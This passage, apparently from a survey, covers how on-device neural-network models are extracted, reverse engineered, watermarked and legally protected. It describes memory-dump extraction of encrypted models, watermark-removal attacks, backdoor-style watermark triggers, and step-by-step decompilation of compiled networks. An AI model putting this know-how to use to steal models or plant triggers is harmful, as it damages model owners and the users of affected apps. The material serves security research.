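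BMO leaves the structure alone. It treats the incoming weights of each unit as an arrow with a length $m$ and a direction $d$, adds noise to the direction, and restores the length:

$$w = m\,d, \qquad w' = m\,\frac{d+\text{noise}}{\lVert d+\text{noise}\rVert}$$

BMO adds noise only to the largest entries of each layer's directions and keeps the lengths of the weights the same. For example, a unit with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise turns 0.8 into 0.9, rescaling to length 5 gives new weights of about (2.77, 4.16). According to the paper, the directions largely determine the shape of the boundaries, while the lengths help to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. Changing the top 10% of entries cut the success rate of one simple attack from 100% to 51%.

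| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed on other devices, on average | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| What counted as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | The wrong answer that the attacker had chosen |
| Best existing defence in the comparison | Retraining: 30% to 44% of attacks failed | 22.32% failed; retraining not included |
| Accuracy lost on ordinary images | 3.29% on average | 1.08% |
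| Attacks that failed when the attacker had the original model | About 20% | 46% at the strongest setting |

The two averages are not comparable because BMO's attackers had to make a model give one particular wrong answer, which is harder than making it give any wrong answer. BMO's lead over existing defences also looks larger because the comparison left out retraining, the strongest alternative to VeilNN in the other paper. At the highest attack strength in that paper, VeilNN stopped 35% of attacks and retraining stopped 30%. Both papers found that adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly, stopped no cross-node attacks.

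Even with these defences, between a third and a half of the attacks succeeded, and an attacker can usually try several pictures. An attacker who obtains the owner's original model succeeds much more often (last row of the table). BMO's copies all have the same structure, so an attacker could try to approximate the original by averaging them. If the noise in each copy is independent, the average of 100 copies contains roughly a tenth as much noise as a single copy. Both teams tested image classifiers on standard research data sets. To use either method, an owner would also have to deliver a different file to every user.

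### What the weights reveal about the training data

A stolen model may also leak information about the people whose data it was trained on. *Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular example was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model on photographs of its patients, an attacker who learns that someone's photograph was among them also learns that the person was a patient.

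Having the weights may not make it much easier to tell whether an example was in the model's training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) states that the best strategy depends mainly on the model's loss on that example, so attacks that use only the model's outputs are nearly as effective as white-box attacks.

The strongest output-based attacks do need other knowledge. The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target, to learn how the loss differs between examples that were in the training set and examples that were not. This requires knowing the training settings and having similar data. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, use the weights to avoid this requirement. Their method relies on a theoretical result about certain networks that have learned to classify all their training examples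 correctly. With further training, the weights $\theta$ of such a network approach, up to scale, a weighted sum over those examples:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction of weight change that would make the network classify example $i$ more confidently. The attacker knows $\theta$, computes $g_i$ for every candidate example, and solves for the coefficients $\lambda_i$. A candidate with a large coefficient was probably in the training set.

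ImpMIA was tested on image networks trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. The pool of 80,000 candidates mixed pictures like these with others. With no false alarms, ImpMIA identified 1.41% of the training pictures, about 350, while the best output-based attack found 0.17%. In a test on a different data set, where the attackers knew how the owner had trained the model and what the data looked like, the best output-based attack found 5.03% and ImpMIA 2.28%. Membership inference requires the attacker to have the candidate pictures already.

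Recovering pictures that the attacker has never seen is harder. Researchers have reconstructed dozens of training images almost perfectly from a network's weights, but Golbari and colleagues note that this has worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple networks. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the main method is unreliable unless the attacker already knows something about the data, because many different training sets fit the same weights. In the networks the paper covers, one picture with a pixel at 0.5 can have the same effect on the weights as two pictures with that pixel at 0.3 and 0.7, each counting half as much. If the real pictures don't span all the dimensions of the input space, false pictures that fit the same weights can be arbitrarily far from them.

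Someone who has the app knows, for instance, that the inputs are photographs and that pixel values stay within a fixed range. In experiments by Refael and colleagues, reconstructions were less accurate the less precisely the attacker knew that range. Guyomard and colleagues attacked SafetyCore with a related method, *model inversion*, which searches for an input typical of a class. It failed, probably because the training pictures for each class were too varied.

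An attacker who steals a fine-tuned language model may be able to find a substitute for its training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, and search public text for passages that would have changed the weights in a similar way. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected text reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the benchmark model. A thief who takes a model based on a public one has both sets of weights, and so has less need for the owner's training data, even if that data stays private.

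### Watermarks

An owner who suspects theft has to show that the other party's model is a copy. A *watermark* is a hidden mark the owner puts in a model for this purpose, but it doesn't prevent copying.

A white-box watermark is embedded in a network's weights or in the values it computes internally. In one early scheme, the owner chooses a secret string of bits and a secret matrix $X$, then adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes the weights $w$ of one layer to encode the string. To check a suspect model, the owner computes $Xw$ and reads each positive entry as 1 and each negative entry as 0. A copy should reproduce the string, while an unrelated model will match about half the bits by chance. The owner needs the suspect model's weights for this check, and getting them may take a court order if the model runs on a server.

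A black-box watermark is built into the model's behaviour. The owner trains the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern, the *trigger*, such as a small square in one corner. The owner can then test a suspect model by sending it images with the trigger.

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, defeated nine published white-box schemes by adding units that don't affect a network's answers. In the toy network, a thief could replace one of the five hidden units with two that have the same incoming weights and half the outgoing weights each. The network would give the same answers, but the second layer's weights would now form a 6-by-32 array, and a secret matrix made for a 5-by-32 array wouldn't fit. When the team worked around the size mismatch, about half the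 bits were still wrong, as in an unrelated model. One scheme had stored the text "this is my signature", which came out as gibberish. The attack needed no training, no data and no knowledge of the watermark, and the models lost no accuracy.

Yan and colleagues also tried to reverse the attack. They could find and merge the added units, but the watermark stayed unreadable because the thief had also rescaled the weights by unknown amounts. They concluded that someone with the original model could compare the two, undo the rescaling and recover the watermark. Most owners have the original, so the attack is less damaging than it first appears. But an owner who can match the two models weight by weight hardly needs a watermark, and would do better to keep dated evidence of having had the model first.

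Many app developers don't know how to watermark a model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *THEMIS* that app stores do it for them. Their tool extracts the model from a finished app, computes a change to some of the weights that makes the model respond to a trigger, and rebuilds the app, all without training. It worked on 327 of 403 Android apps from Google Play, or 81%. It failed on the others because it could not repackage the app or could not extract an encrypted model.

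A watermark counted as successful if the app still ran and responded to the trigger, regardless of how accurate the app remained. In separate tests on standard data sets, the watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the tool had plenty of suitable data. Without such data, which an app store often wouldn't have, a traffic-sign model's accuracy fell from 88.06% to 75.30%.

This kind of watermark is also a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model fail. In a skin cancer app, the researchers' trigger changed the answer "melanoma" to "dermatofibroma", a harmless growth. In an app that reads banknotes to blind people, it made a 20-euro note read as 5 euros. Anyone who learns the trigger can cause these errors, and anyone with the THEMIS tool can create new ones. Huang and colleagues recommend restricting it to authorised app stores, but they have published its source code.

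They found that the watermark survives when a thief trains a new model on the stolen model's answers. They did not test fine-tuning or pruning (deleting unimportant weights), arguing that models in the shipped format can't be trained. That argument is weak, because Guyomard and colleagues easily converted such a model into a trainable one. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that a thief can also disturb the trigger with code that alters inputs or outputs as they pass between the user and the model.

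Neither kind of watermark normally helps against structure piracy. A competitor who copies only the design trains new weights from random values, so the new weights contain no mark and were never trained on the trigger. A similar design is weak evidence of copying by itself, because many developers start from the same public models.

### What the law prohibits

Proof of copying helps the owner only if the copying was illegal. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The act prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy, but its definition of the term expressly excludes reverse engineering. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, similarly permits anyone to observe, study, disassemble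 or test a product that is available to the public, or one that they lawfully possess, unless in the latter case they are under a valid duty not to acquire the secret.

The requirement of reasonable measures is a problem for many owners. The 403 apps in the THEMIS study contained 1,366 models, of which only 21 were encrypted. A court could well decide that a company that ships unprotected weights to the public has not tried to keep them secret. Even weak protection may therefore help in court as evidence that the owner tried.

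Owners can ban reverse engineering in their terms of use, and American courts have enforced such bans as contracts. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld damages against a company that had reverse engineered a program despite a ban in the program's licence. It is less clear whether breaking such a term also makes the reverse engineering "improper" under trade secret law. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that it does not under that state's law.

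The EU directive allows contracts to restrict reverse engineering, subject to limits in other laws. The Software Directive of 2009 sets such limits by voiding terms that forbid a lawful user to study how a program works while running it, or to decompile the program where this is necessary to make other software work with it. Both rules apply to computer programs, and it is unsettled whether a file of weights is one.

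A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user extracts a model and passes it on, the recipient has not breached the user's contract with the owner. The owner may still have a trade secret claim against a recipient who knew, or should have known, that the user had obtained or disclosed the model unlawfully.

Copyright would be more useful, because it applies to everyone and does not depend on secrecy, but American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned a picture that its owner attributed entirely to a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Weights, which the ruling did not address, have the same difficulty, because an algorithm computes them and nobody chooses their values. An owner could reply that people chose the data, structure and training settings,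 but those choices shape the process, and hardly anyone could predict a single weight from them. EU law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which raises much the same question.

Copyright protects the app's ordinary code, so a thief who copies the whole app infringes that copyright. American law also prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. An owner who encrypts a model may be able to use this rule, but probably only if the lock also protects copyrighted material, such as code.

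Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproduced in their parameters. Both were first-instance judgments, open to appeal, and concerned the rights of photographers and songwriters respectively. If the Munich view prevails, someone who copies a model's weights may infringe the songwriters' copyright without infringing any right of the model's owner.

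Copyright does little to protect a network's structure, because it does not cover methods or ideas. A patent can cover a new method, even against someone who discovered the design by lawful reverse engineering. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), an American appeals court held that merely applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not patentable. That leaves room for patents on new network designs, but a patent application normally makes the design public. To enforce the patent, the owner must show that a rival's product uses the design, which may require reverse engineering the rival's model.

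## Taking the model file out of an application

Both kinds of piracy usually begin with the model's file. An attacker can search for it among the application's files without running the application (*static extraction*), or run the application and capture the model from memory (*dynamic extraction*). Static extraction is enough when the owner ships the model unprotected. Dynamic extraction also works on many encrypted models, because the application has to decrypt them before using them.

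### Recognising a model

An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack. The model inside is easy to recognise because the inference engine has to recognise it too. Files in the .tflite format usually carry a version marker, "TFL2" or "TFL3". Many other formats use Protocol Buffers, Google's general-purpose way of encoding structured data, and contain readable layer names such as "conv1" and "relu". File names are a less reliable way to identify models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps by hand and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention.

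They therefore built a tool, ModelXRay, that also looks for the engine. It searches an app's compiled libraries for telltale words such as "tensorflow" or "caffe", and looks for files over 8 KB with a likely name or in a likely folder. To tell whether a file is encrypted, ModelXRay measures its entropy, that is, how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

$$H=-\sum_{b=0}^{255}p_b\log_2 p_b$$

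Here $p_b$ is the share of bytes with the value $b$. A file that uses all 256 values equally often has the maximum score of 8, and a file that uses only two values equally often scores 1. Encrypted data looks random, so it scores almost 8, while unencrypted models typically score between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and ruled out compressed files, which also score high.

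A study using ModelXRay covered 46,753 trending, new or recently updated apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Of the 1,468 apps that contained models, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted. This overall rate mostly reflects one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied about 77% of the apps with models. In that store, 66% of the apps with models used encryption, compared with only 26% on Google Play.

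Even 26% may be slightly too high. The team examined 23 of the Google Play apps that ModelXRay had flagged as encrypted and found that two used no encryption and one used no machine learning. The survey also leaves out 109 apps that contained an engine but no model, and so must download one after installation.

Later samples suggest that encryption has stayed rare on Google Play. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) found encrypted models in 85 of 1,511 popular apps from 2021, or 6%, which is consistent with the low figure from the THEMIS study. However, 1,025 of the apps used a custom format that common tools could not read. Such a format hinders someone who wants to inspect the weights, but does less to stop someone who copies the app's own engine along with the file.

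### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption at rest protects a file while it lies in storage. If $c$ is the encrypted file, $k$ the key and $D$ the decryption routine, the app computes

$$m = D_k(c)$$

and hands the plaintext model $m$ to the engine. An attacker needs either $k$ or $m$, and both end up on the attacker's own device. Some developers even ship the key inside the app, as Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, point out. Hiding the key better, or fetching it from a server at every start, protects $k$ but leaves $m$ in memory, where an ordinary engine has to read it.

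Sun and colleagues wrote a second tool, ModelXtractor, to show how little skill it takes to capture $m$. It inserts code into the running app and, by default, copies each large block of memory just before the app releases it. By then the app has loaded and decrypted the whole model, and most programs release memory through a few standard functions that are easy to watch. ModelXtractor then searches the copied blocks for the same markers that identify a model file. If the format is unknown, it takes the block exactly as large as the encrypted file, because programmers usually reserve that much memory for the decrypted model.

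This default method captured 12 of the 15 models that the paper lists individually. For the other three, the team copied the app's working memory or intercepted the functions that load or decrypt the model. A developer could defeat the default method by overwriting the decrypted model before releasing the memory, but that would not stop an attacker who intercepts decryption.

Extra layers of encryption did not help either. One loan app encrypted each model separately, packed the results into an archive and encrypted that too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. The developers of a malware detector left its model unencrypted and instead encrypted the input features, of which there were more than a thousand, apparently assuming that nobody could use the model without knowing its inputs. The researchers intercepted the decryption function and read the features.

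Companies that sell ready-made models often have the app check a licence before it decrypts the model. App developers ship the licence file with the app, usually unprotected, so a thief can copy the licence instead of extracting the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, and 12 companies used the same one. Some of this sharing may be legitimate, but licences can be expensive enough to tempt a thief. Face++, a Chinese vendor, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline.

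### How often extraction succeeds

Sun and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on 82 apps and allowed two hours for each. In 53 of them, they never reached a running model. Some apps required a phone number from a particular region or a local bank account, and others would not install on the test phones. From the remaining 29 apps they extracted 18 models, which is 62% of the 29 (the paper gives 66%) and 22% of all 82. The lower figure understates the danger to any one owner, because a thief who wants a particular model can open the bank account its app requires.

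App developers buy many of their models from the same few vendors, so one extraction can expose many apps. The 18 models appeared in 347 apps with the same protection. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies and heard back from five, two of which said they had no practical way to protect their models.

Ren and colleagues built DeMistify, a tool that leaves the model in the app and makes the app run it on the attacker's inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to decrypt it. The tool finds the compiled libraries that do the machine learning, traces back to the functions the rest of the app uses to call them, and generates a script that calls those functions in the right order with the attacker's input, such as a photograph. The app checks the licence, decrypts the model and prepares the input as usual. Generating a script took about a minute per app.

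| | ModelXtractor | DeMistify |
|---|---|---|
| Apps searched | 46,753 from three stores | 427,471 from Google Play |
| Apps attacked | 82 flagged as having encrypted models | 1,511, with or without encryption |
| Successes | 18 | 1,250 (83%) |
| Successes with encrypted models | 18 of the 29 that ran | 38 of 85 (45%) |
| What the attacker obtains | The decrypted model | The model's answers |

The 83% applies to apps that had already passed a manual check. An automated search had flagged 2,207 apps, and the team removed those that crashed, contained garbled code or offered no recognisable machine learning service. DeMistify might also have failed on some of the removed apps. It succeeded more often with apps that used custom model formats (92%) than with those that had plaintext models (68%). Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps many of the custom-format apps rely on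 the same commercial toolkits, so a method that works on one works on most.

DeMistify gives the attacker only black-box access to a model, although Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe it as extracting models. Black-box access is enough to run a rival service on someone else's model, or to collect training data for a surrogate. Ren and colleagues used a face app's smile detector to label photographs, then trained a surrogate on the labels. Adversarial examples made with the surrogate fooled the original detector 11% of the time when the surrogate was trained on 3,000 photographs, and 42% of the time when it was trained on 24,000.

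### Which attacks other researchers could reproduce

Nayan and colleagues examined how well research on model extraction holds up in practice. They list 25 published attacks, ten of which came with public code, and they reproduced eight. They reproduced three of the four attacks that take the model from files or memory, the highest share for any type, and two of the 14 that infer it from side channels, such as cache use or radiation. One of the reproduced attacks was by Sun and colleagues, but this was not an independent check because one researcher worked on both papers. The team reproduced more of the defences, 16 of 25.

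Static extraction can cover a whole app store automatically, but dynamic extraction requires someone to get each app to run its model. Nayan and colleagues therefore consider even ordinary encryption highly effective against large-scale theft. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, who needed less than an hour for the easiest apps and several hours for the hardest. Both papers predate AI agents that can register with an app and navigate its menus, so dynamic extraction may now take less human labour.

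An extracted model is also useless until the thief knows what its inputs and outputs mean. An image model may expect pixel values from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and its output may be a list of unlabelled scores. The app's code often contains this information, but the thief has to find it. Sun and colleagues considered this a minor obstacle, since more than 81% of the apps they studied contained models that a thief could use directly. Huang and colleagues, who also covered more recent attacks, still regard model theft as far from trivial, mainly because of custom encryption and custom engines.

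### Apple's built-in models

Apple offers encryption to developers who ship Core ML models in their apps, yet many of its own built-in models are readable. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model artifacts: 98 self-contained files, 909 compiled bundles and 130 loose data files. These came from six system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV, from an older iPhone, and from the virtual test device. The same model often appears on several platforms, and they counted each copy, so there are fewer distinct models.

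Of the 1,137 artifacts, 368 contained learned parameters in plaintext. For some formats, the file's own description shows this. For separate weight files, the researchers read a sample of up to 64 KiB as 32-bit numbers. They counted a file as plaintext if at least 95% of the numbers were finite and their standard deviation was below a million. Encrypted bytes would almost certainly fail this test because they look random, and random 32-bit numbers differ by dozens of orders of magnitude when read as floating-point values.

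The test found 281 readable weight files totaling 369.61 MiB. However, a sample of only zeros also passes the test, and for 43 of the files the sample contained a single repeated value. Excluding these files leaves 238 files and 177.14 MiB, less than half the original volume. Agyemang and colleagues give this stricter count only for weight files and do not recalculate the figure of 368 artifacts.

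The other 769 artifacts may still be unprotected. Many store quantised weights or decision trees in layouts the test does not detect, and the researchers found no sign of encryption in any of the containers.

An attacker who can read a model's weights still has to make the model run. Apple's compiled bundles lack a manifest file that the company's desktop tools require but its phones do not. The researchers wrote a converter that recovers the network's description and weights from a bundle, rewrites the description for the desktop tools, and checks that the result loads and makes a prediction. It succeeded with 155 of 855 bundles. Another 566 lacked the kind of description the converter needs, but ran unmodified in Apple's own software. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the converted models give the same answers as the originals do on a phone.

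An attacker who has the network may still lack a component needed to run it. For Apple's American English text-message filter, the researchers had the network and the 0.85 score above which it labels a message promotional. But they could not find the component that turns text into the numbers the network expects, so they tested the network with an improvised replacement. Apple's Indian English filter accepts text directly. It classified all 20 test messages correctly, but when the researchers inserted invisible characters, its classification of 13 changed.

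The 16-byte edit to Apple's interaction-prediction model also shows how openly these weights are stored. The weight file is only 208 bytes long, and reading it did not require a jailbroken device, although editing it did. Agyemang and colleagues overwrote four adjacent weights with extreme values. The model then switched from grouping events to showing the most recent one for every test input except one, which became a tie. The researchers loaded the altered model themselves and did not observe a system service acting on its answers. Restarting the device restored the original behaviour.

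Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One was about a hand-gesture model that crashes an app that loads it, and the others were about internal build codes and a storage path in the models' metadata. Apple reproduced the crash, replied that it "only crashes your own application process", and declined all three reports because none involved crossing a security boundary. The researchers agreed. They had not reported the readable weights or the missing integrity check, so Apple's reply does not show whether the company considers these weights secret. Some of the models, such as the one that predicts when a phone will finish charging, may not be worth protecting.

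### Gemini Nano and Apple's language model

Language models are more valuable, and Google and Apple have protected theirs differently. Chrome stores Gemini Nano as an ordinary, unencrypted file on the user's disk, and in 2024 hobbyists converted the model for use outside the browser.

Researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, could not obtain the plaintext weights of Apple's on-device language model, though they could query it because Apple lets app developers call the model. Apple's weights are probably harder to obtain than Chrome's because Apple controls the device's software. It designs both the operating system and the chip, so it can decrypt weights where neither apps nor ordinary users can read them. Chrome mostly runs on operating systems that Google does not control, and the user can open any file that Chrome saves. Another attacker might still obtain Apple's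 weights, particularly one who can break the device's boot protections.

### From the file to a trainable model

Engines such as LiteRT compute a model's outputs but normally not the derivatives that fine-tuning needs. A parameter pirate therefore has to move the weights into training software such as PyTorch. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*, automated this with a tool called REOM. It uses the open ONNX format as a bridge between the shipped file and a version of the network that can compute derivatives again. (If the owner has compiled the model to machine code, the attacker must first decompile it with a tool such as *NeuroDeX*.)

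REOM converted 92.6% of 244 real-world .tflite models, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues. Adversarial attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without access to derivatives. These rates measure how often the attacks fool a model, not how well a stolen copy learns a new task. But the backward pass that computes derivatives for an image's pixels can also compute them for the weights. Huang and colleagues describe a related tool, TIM, that also recovers the app's code for preparing inputs and interpreting outputs, so the thief no longer has to guess what the inputs and outputs mean.

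If the file holds quantised weights, the converter must also turn the integers back into decimals. The file contains the numbers needed for this, because the engine needs them too. Besides the scale $s$, many files include a *zero point* $z$, the integer that stands for a weight of zero. It allows the available integers to cover a range that is not centred on zero. A stored integer $w_q$ then becomes

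$$w = s\,(w_q - z)$$

With $s = 0.02$, $z = 3$ and $w_q = 57$, the weight is 0.02 × (57 − 3) = 1.08.

The thief cannot recover the precision the owner lost by rounding. When the owner quantised the model, every weight between 1.07 and 1.09 became 57, and all of them come back as 1.08. The rounding error is therefore at most 0.01, half the scale. The error can be larger for weights outside the range the integers can represent. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, which here corresponds to weights from −2.62 to 2.48, so an original weight of 3 would come back as 2.48.

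Rounding errors partly cancel when a network adds up many products. Each unit in the second layer of the toy network has 32 inputs. If every input were 1, the errors could total at most 0.32, but would typically total about 0.03. This fits the experience with SafetyCore's converted weights.

Dequantisation matters for parameter piracy because fine-tuning changes weights in small steps. Suppose a training step should raise the weight of 1.08 by 0.005, to 1.085. If the thief kept the weight as an integer, 1.085 would round back to 57 and the step would have no effect, however often the thief repeated it. With decimals, three such steps bring the weight to 1.095, which rounds to 58. A thief can therefore dequantise the stolen weights, replace the last layer, fine-tune the network on a new task, and quantise it again to ship in their own app.

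## Recovering structure and weights from compiled programs and physical signals

Model owners can use a deep learning compiler, such as the open-source TVM or Facebook's Glow, to turn a network into machine code, so that a thief finds no model file. The machine code does not label which loops are convolutions.

An engine such as LiteRT has one general convolution routine and reads each layer's sizes from the model file. A compiler like Glow writes a separate function for each layer, with that layer's sizes fixed in the code, as Wu, Kim and colleagues explain in *DnD* (2022). For the toy network, the compiler would write one function for the two 3-by-3 kernels, one for the five hidden units and one for the two outputs.

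The compiler also reorganises the network to make it faster. When a bias and a ReLU follow a convolution, it usually merges all three into one function (*operator fusion*), so that the processor doesn't have to write each number to memory and read it back between steps. The compiler may also unroll a short loop, writing out every repetition in full.

The compiler often changes the order of the weights too. Many processors can multiply four or eight pairs of numbers with one instruction, which works best when the numbers are side by side in memory. Suppose a layer has four kernels, a, b, c and d. The original model lists all nine weights of a, then all nine of b, and so on. The compiler may store them as a1, b1, c1, d1, a2, b2, c2, d2 and so on, so that one instruction loads the first weight of every kernel. The weights are all still there, unencrypted, but anyone who reads them in the original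 order gets a scrambled network.

The way a compiled model is packaged sometimes reveals much of its structure and weights. *LibSteal* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2023) describes a TVM package of three files: a library with the layer functions, a text file that lists the connections, and a file of weights. An attacker with all three has much less to work out than one with a single self-contained program, which both TVM and Glow can produce.

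### Why an ordinary decompiler is not enough

A *decompiler* turns machine code back into something closer to the original source. General-purpose decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays produce C-like code. For a compiled network, this code is full of long loops and bit operations, and Wu, Kim and colleagues found that it varies greatly with the compiler, processor and layer size. A thief who wants to fine-tune the network needs to know which loops are convolutions, and what kernel and stride (the step by which the kernel moves) each one uses.

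Compiled networks have properties that make them easier to reverse engineer. For example, ReLU always takes the larger of zero and its input, however the compiler arranges the instructions. BTD, the decompiler that Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) present in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, relies on such invariants. The code is also unusually regular, with nested loops and no calls to the operating system.

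Because of this regularity, a single input runs every part of the network, and almost any input of the right format will do, even a meaningless image. By contrast, someone who copies a network by recording its answers needs many realistic inputs, which may be hard to get if, for example, the owner trained it on medical images.

### From machine code to a graph

A decompiler for neural networks first has to find the functions that implement layers. DnD, a tool by Wu, Kim and colleagues, selects as candidates the functions that contain at least two nested loops or call mathematical routines such as the exponential. The function that calls the most candidates is probably the main inference function, so DnD discards every candidate that function doesn't call.

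DnD next identifies the type of each layer using *symbolic execution*, which runs code on symbols instead of numbers and produces a formula. If a function multiplies its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ by stored numbers and adds the products, symbolic execution yields $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Running every repetition of every loop this way would take far too long, so DnD runs each loop body once and records how often the loop repeats. It then compares the resulting formula with templates, which its developers made by compiling one example of each known layer type.

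Convolutional and fully connected layers both produce a sum of products, so DnD tells them apart by counting loops. A fully connected layer needs two, one over the inputs and one over the outputs, while a convolution needs at least four because the kernel also moves across the image.

The decompiler rebuilds the graph by matching the memory addresses that each function writes to and reads from. If the toy network's first function writes 32 numbers starting at address 5000, and the second function reads 32 numbers starting at 5000, the second layer takes its input from the first. In a ResNet, the function that adds two branches reads from two such addresses. BTD records the addresses while the program runs, and DnD calculates them from the code.

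### One convolution layer by hand

The toy network's first layer slides two 3-by-3 kernels over a 6-by-6 image, with step 1 and no padding. An attacker knows none of this at the start. Suppose that the compiler has left the loops intact and that symbolic execution gives the following formula (without the bias):

$$\text{out}[c][i][j] = \sum_{u}\sum_{v}\ \text{in}[i+u][j+v]\times W[c][u][v]$$

The loop over $c$ repeats twice, those over $i$ and $j$ four times each, and those over $u$ and $v$ three times each. The variables $c$, $i$ and $j$ index the output, so it has two channels of 4 by 4 numbers. The variables $u$ and $v$ occur only inside the sum, so they run over the kernel, which is 3 by 3. The array $W$ also depends on $c$, so each of the two output channels has its own kernel, for a total of 18 weights.

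If the compiler has unrolled or rearranged the loops, the attacker can use memory sizes instead. While the function runs, it reads 144 bytes of input, 72 bytes of weights and 8 bytes of biases, and writes 128 bytes of output. At four bytes per number, that is 36 inputs, 18 weights, 2 biases and 32 outputs.

The formula for a single output contains nine products. Counted in bytes from the first, the nine inputs lie at

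$$0,\ 4,\ 8,\quad 24,\ 28,\ 32,\quad 48,\ 52,\ 56$$

They come in runs of three neighbours, so the kernel size $K$ is 3. Nine inputs for a 3-by-3 kernel means one input channel. Each run starts 24 bytes after the previous one, so a row of the image has six numbers. The number of output channels follows from the size of the weight region:

$$\text{output channels}=\frac{\text{number of weights}}{\text{input channels}\times K^2}=\frac{18}{1\times 9}=2$$

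The output therefore has 32 / 2 = 16 numbers per channel, or 4 by 4. Only the stride $S$ and the padding $P$ (the width of the border of zeros) are still missing. With $I$ and $O$ for the input and output heights, they satisfy

$$O=\left\lfloor\frac{I+2P-K}{S}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $I=6$, $K=3$ and $O=4$, a stride of 1 without padding fits. So does a stride of 2 with a padding of 2, since (6 + 4 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 rounds down to 3. The tool in *NeuroDeX* tries small values first and takes the first pair that fits, which is correct here. BTD works out the padding separately, by comparing the size of the array the layer reads with the size of the array the previous layer wrote. An attacker could also look at the neighbouring output, whose inputs start four bytes further on if the stride is 1 and eight if it is 2.

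The weights may still be in the wrong order. If the compiler has interleaved the two kernels, the nine weights in the formula for one output lie at byte offsets 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 64, and the other kernel's weights fill the gaps. The attacker recovers the first kernel by taking every second weight. In one of the TVM programs that Liu and colleagues analysed, neighbouring inputs are 4 bytes apart, but the weights that multiply them are 128 bytes apart, with 31 other weights between them.

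The decompiler can also detect fused layers. If the formula for an output ends by taking the larger of the sum and zero, the function contains a ReLU, which the decompiler can list as a separate layer.

### Four decompilers compared

| | DnD | LibSteal | BTD | NeuroDeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The program | Only TVM's library of layer functions | The program and one valid input | The program and one valid input |
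| How it recognises layers | Compares formulas with templates | Compares code with newly compiled layers | Classifier trained on machine code | Array sizes and a language model |
| Compilers | TVM, Glow | TVM | TVM, Glow, NNFusion | TVM, Glow |
| What it recovers | Structure and weights | Structure only | Structure and weights | Structure and weights |
| Result | All 15 test programs correct | 63% to 91% of layers | 59 of 65 programs correct | 88 programs nearly exact after corrections; 8 quantised ones approximate |

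DnD's 15 programs came from three networks, which Wu, Kim and colleagues compiled for up to three types of processor. Each recovered network gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test inputs. The largest had only 3.4 million parameters, and *NeuroDeX* argues that symbolic execution is too slow for much larger networks. DnD also supported only 59 of the 70 operations in a collection of 37 popular models. It couldn't handle sorting, searching or loops that feed a layer's output back into itself.

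Wu, Kim and colleagues also tried DnD on a real circuit board from the chip maker NXP. They used a debugger to dump the program, then recovered its image classifier. They used the recovered weights to alter test images, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 88.4% to 11.4%. An attack without the weights, under the same limit on how much each pixel could change, reduced it only to 57.3%.

LibSteal works with much less information. Many functions in a TVM library begin by checking that the incoming arrays have the right dimensions, so the sizes appear in the code as constants. LibSteal lists the layers that could turn the given input size into the given output size, compiles each one, and compares the results with the unknown function. In one example, an unknown layer reduced 64 channels of 32 by 32 numbers to 64 channels of 16 by 16. Its code had a similarity of 0.94 to max pooling (which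 keeps the largest number in each small square), 0.52 to average pooling and 0.27 to a convolution.

The library contains each distinct function only once, however. If a network uses the same layer four times, the program calls the same function four times, and the library doesn't show how often. Zhang, Wang and Wu retrained the incomplete designs to see how much this mattered:

| Network | Layers recovered | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the retrained copy |
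|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit reader | 10 of 11 | 99.17% | 99.04% |
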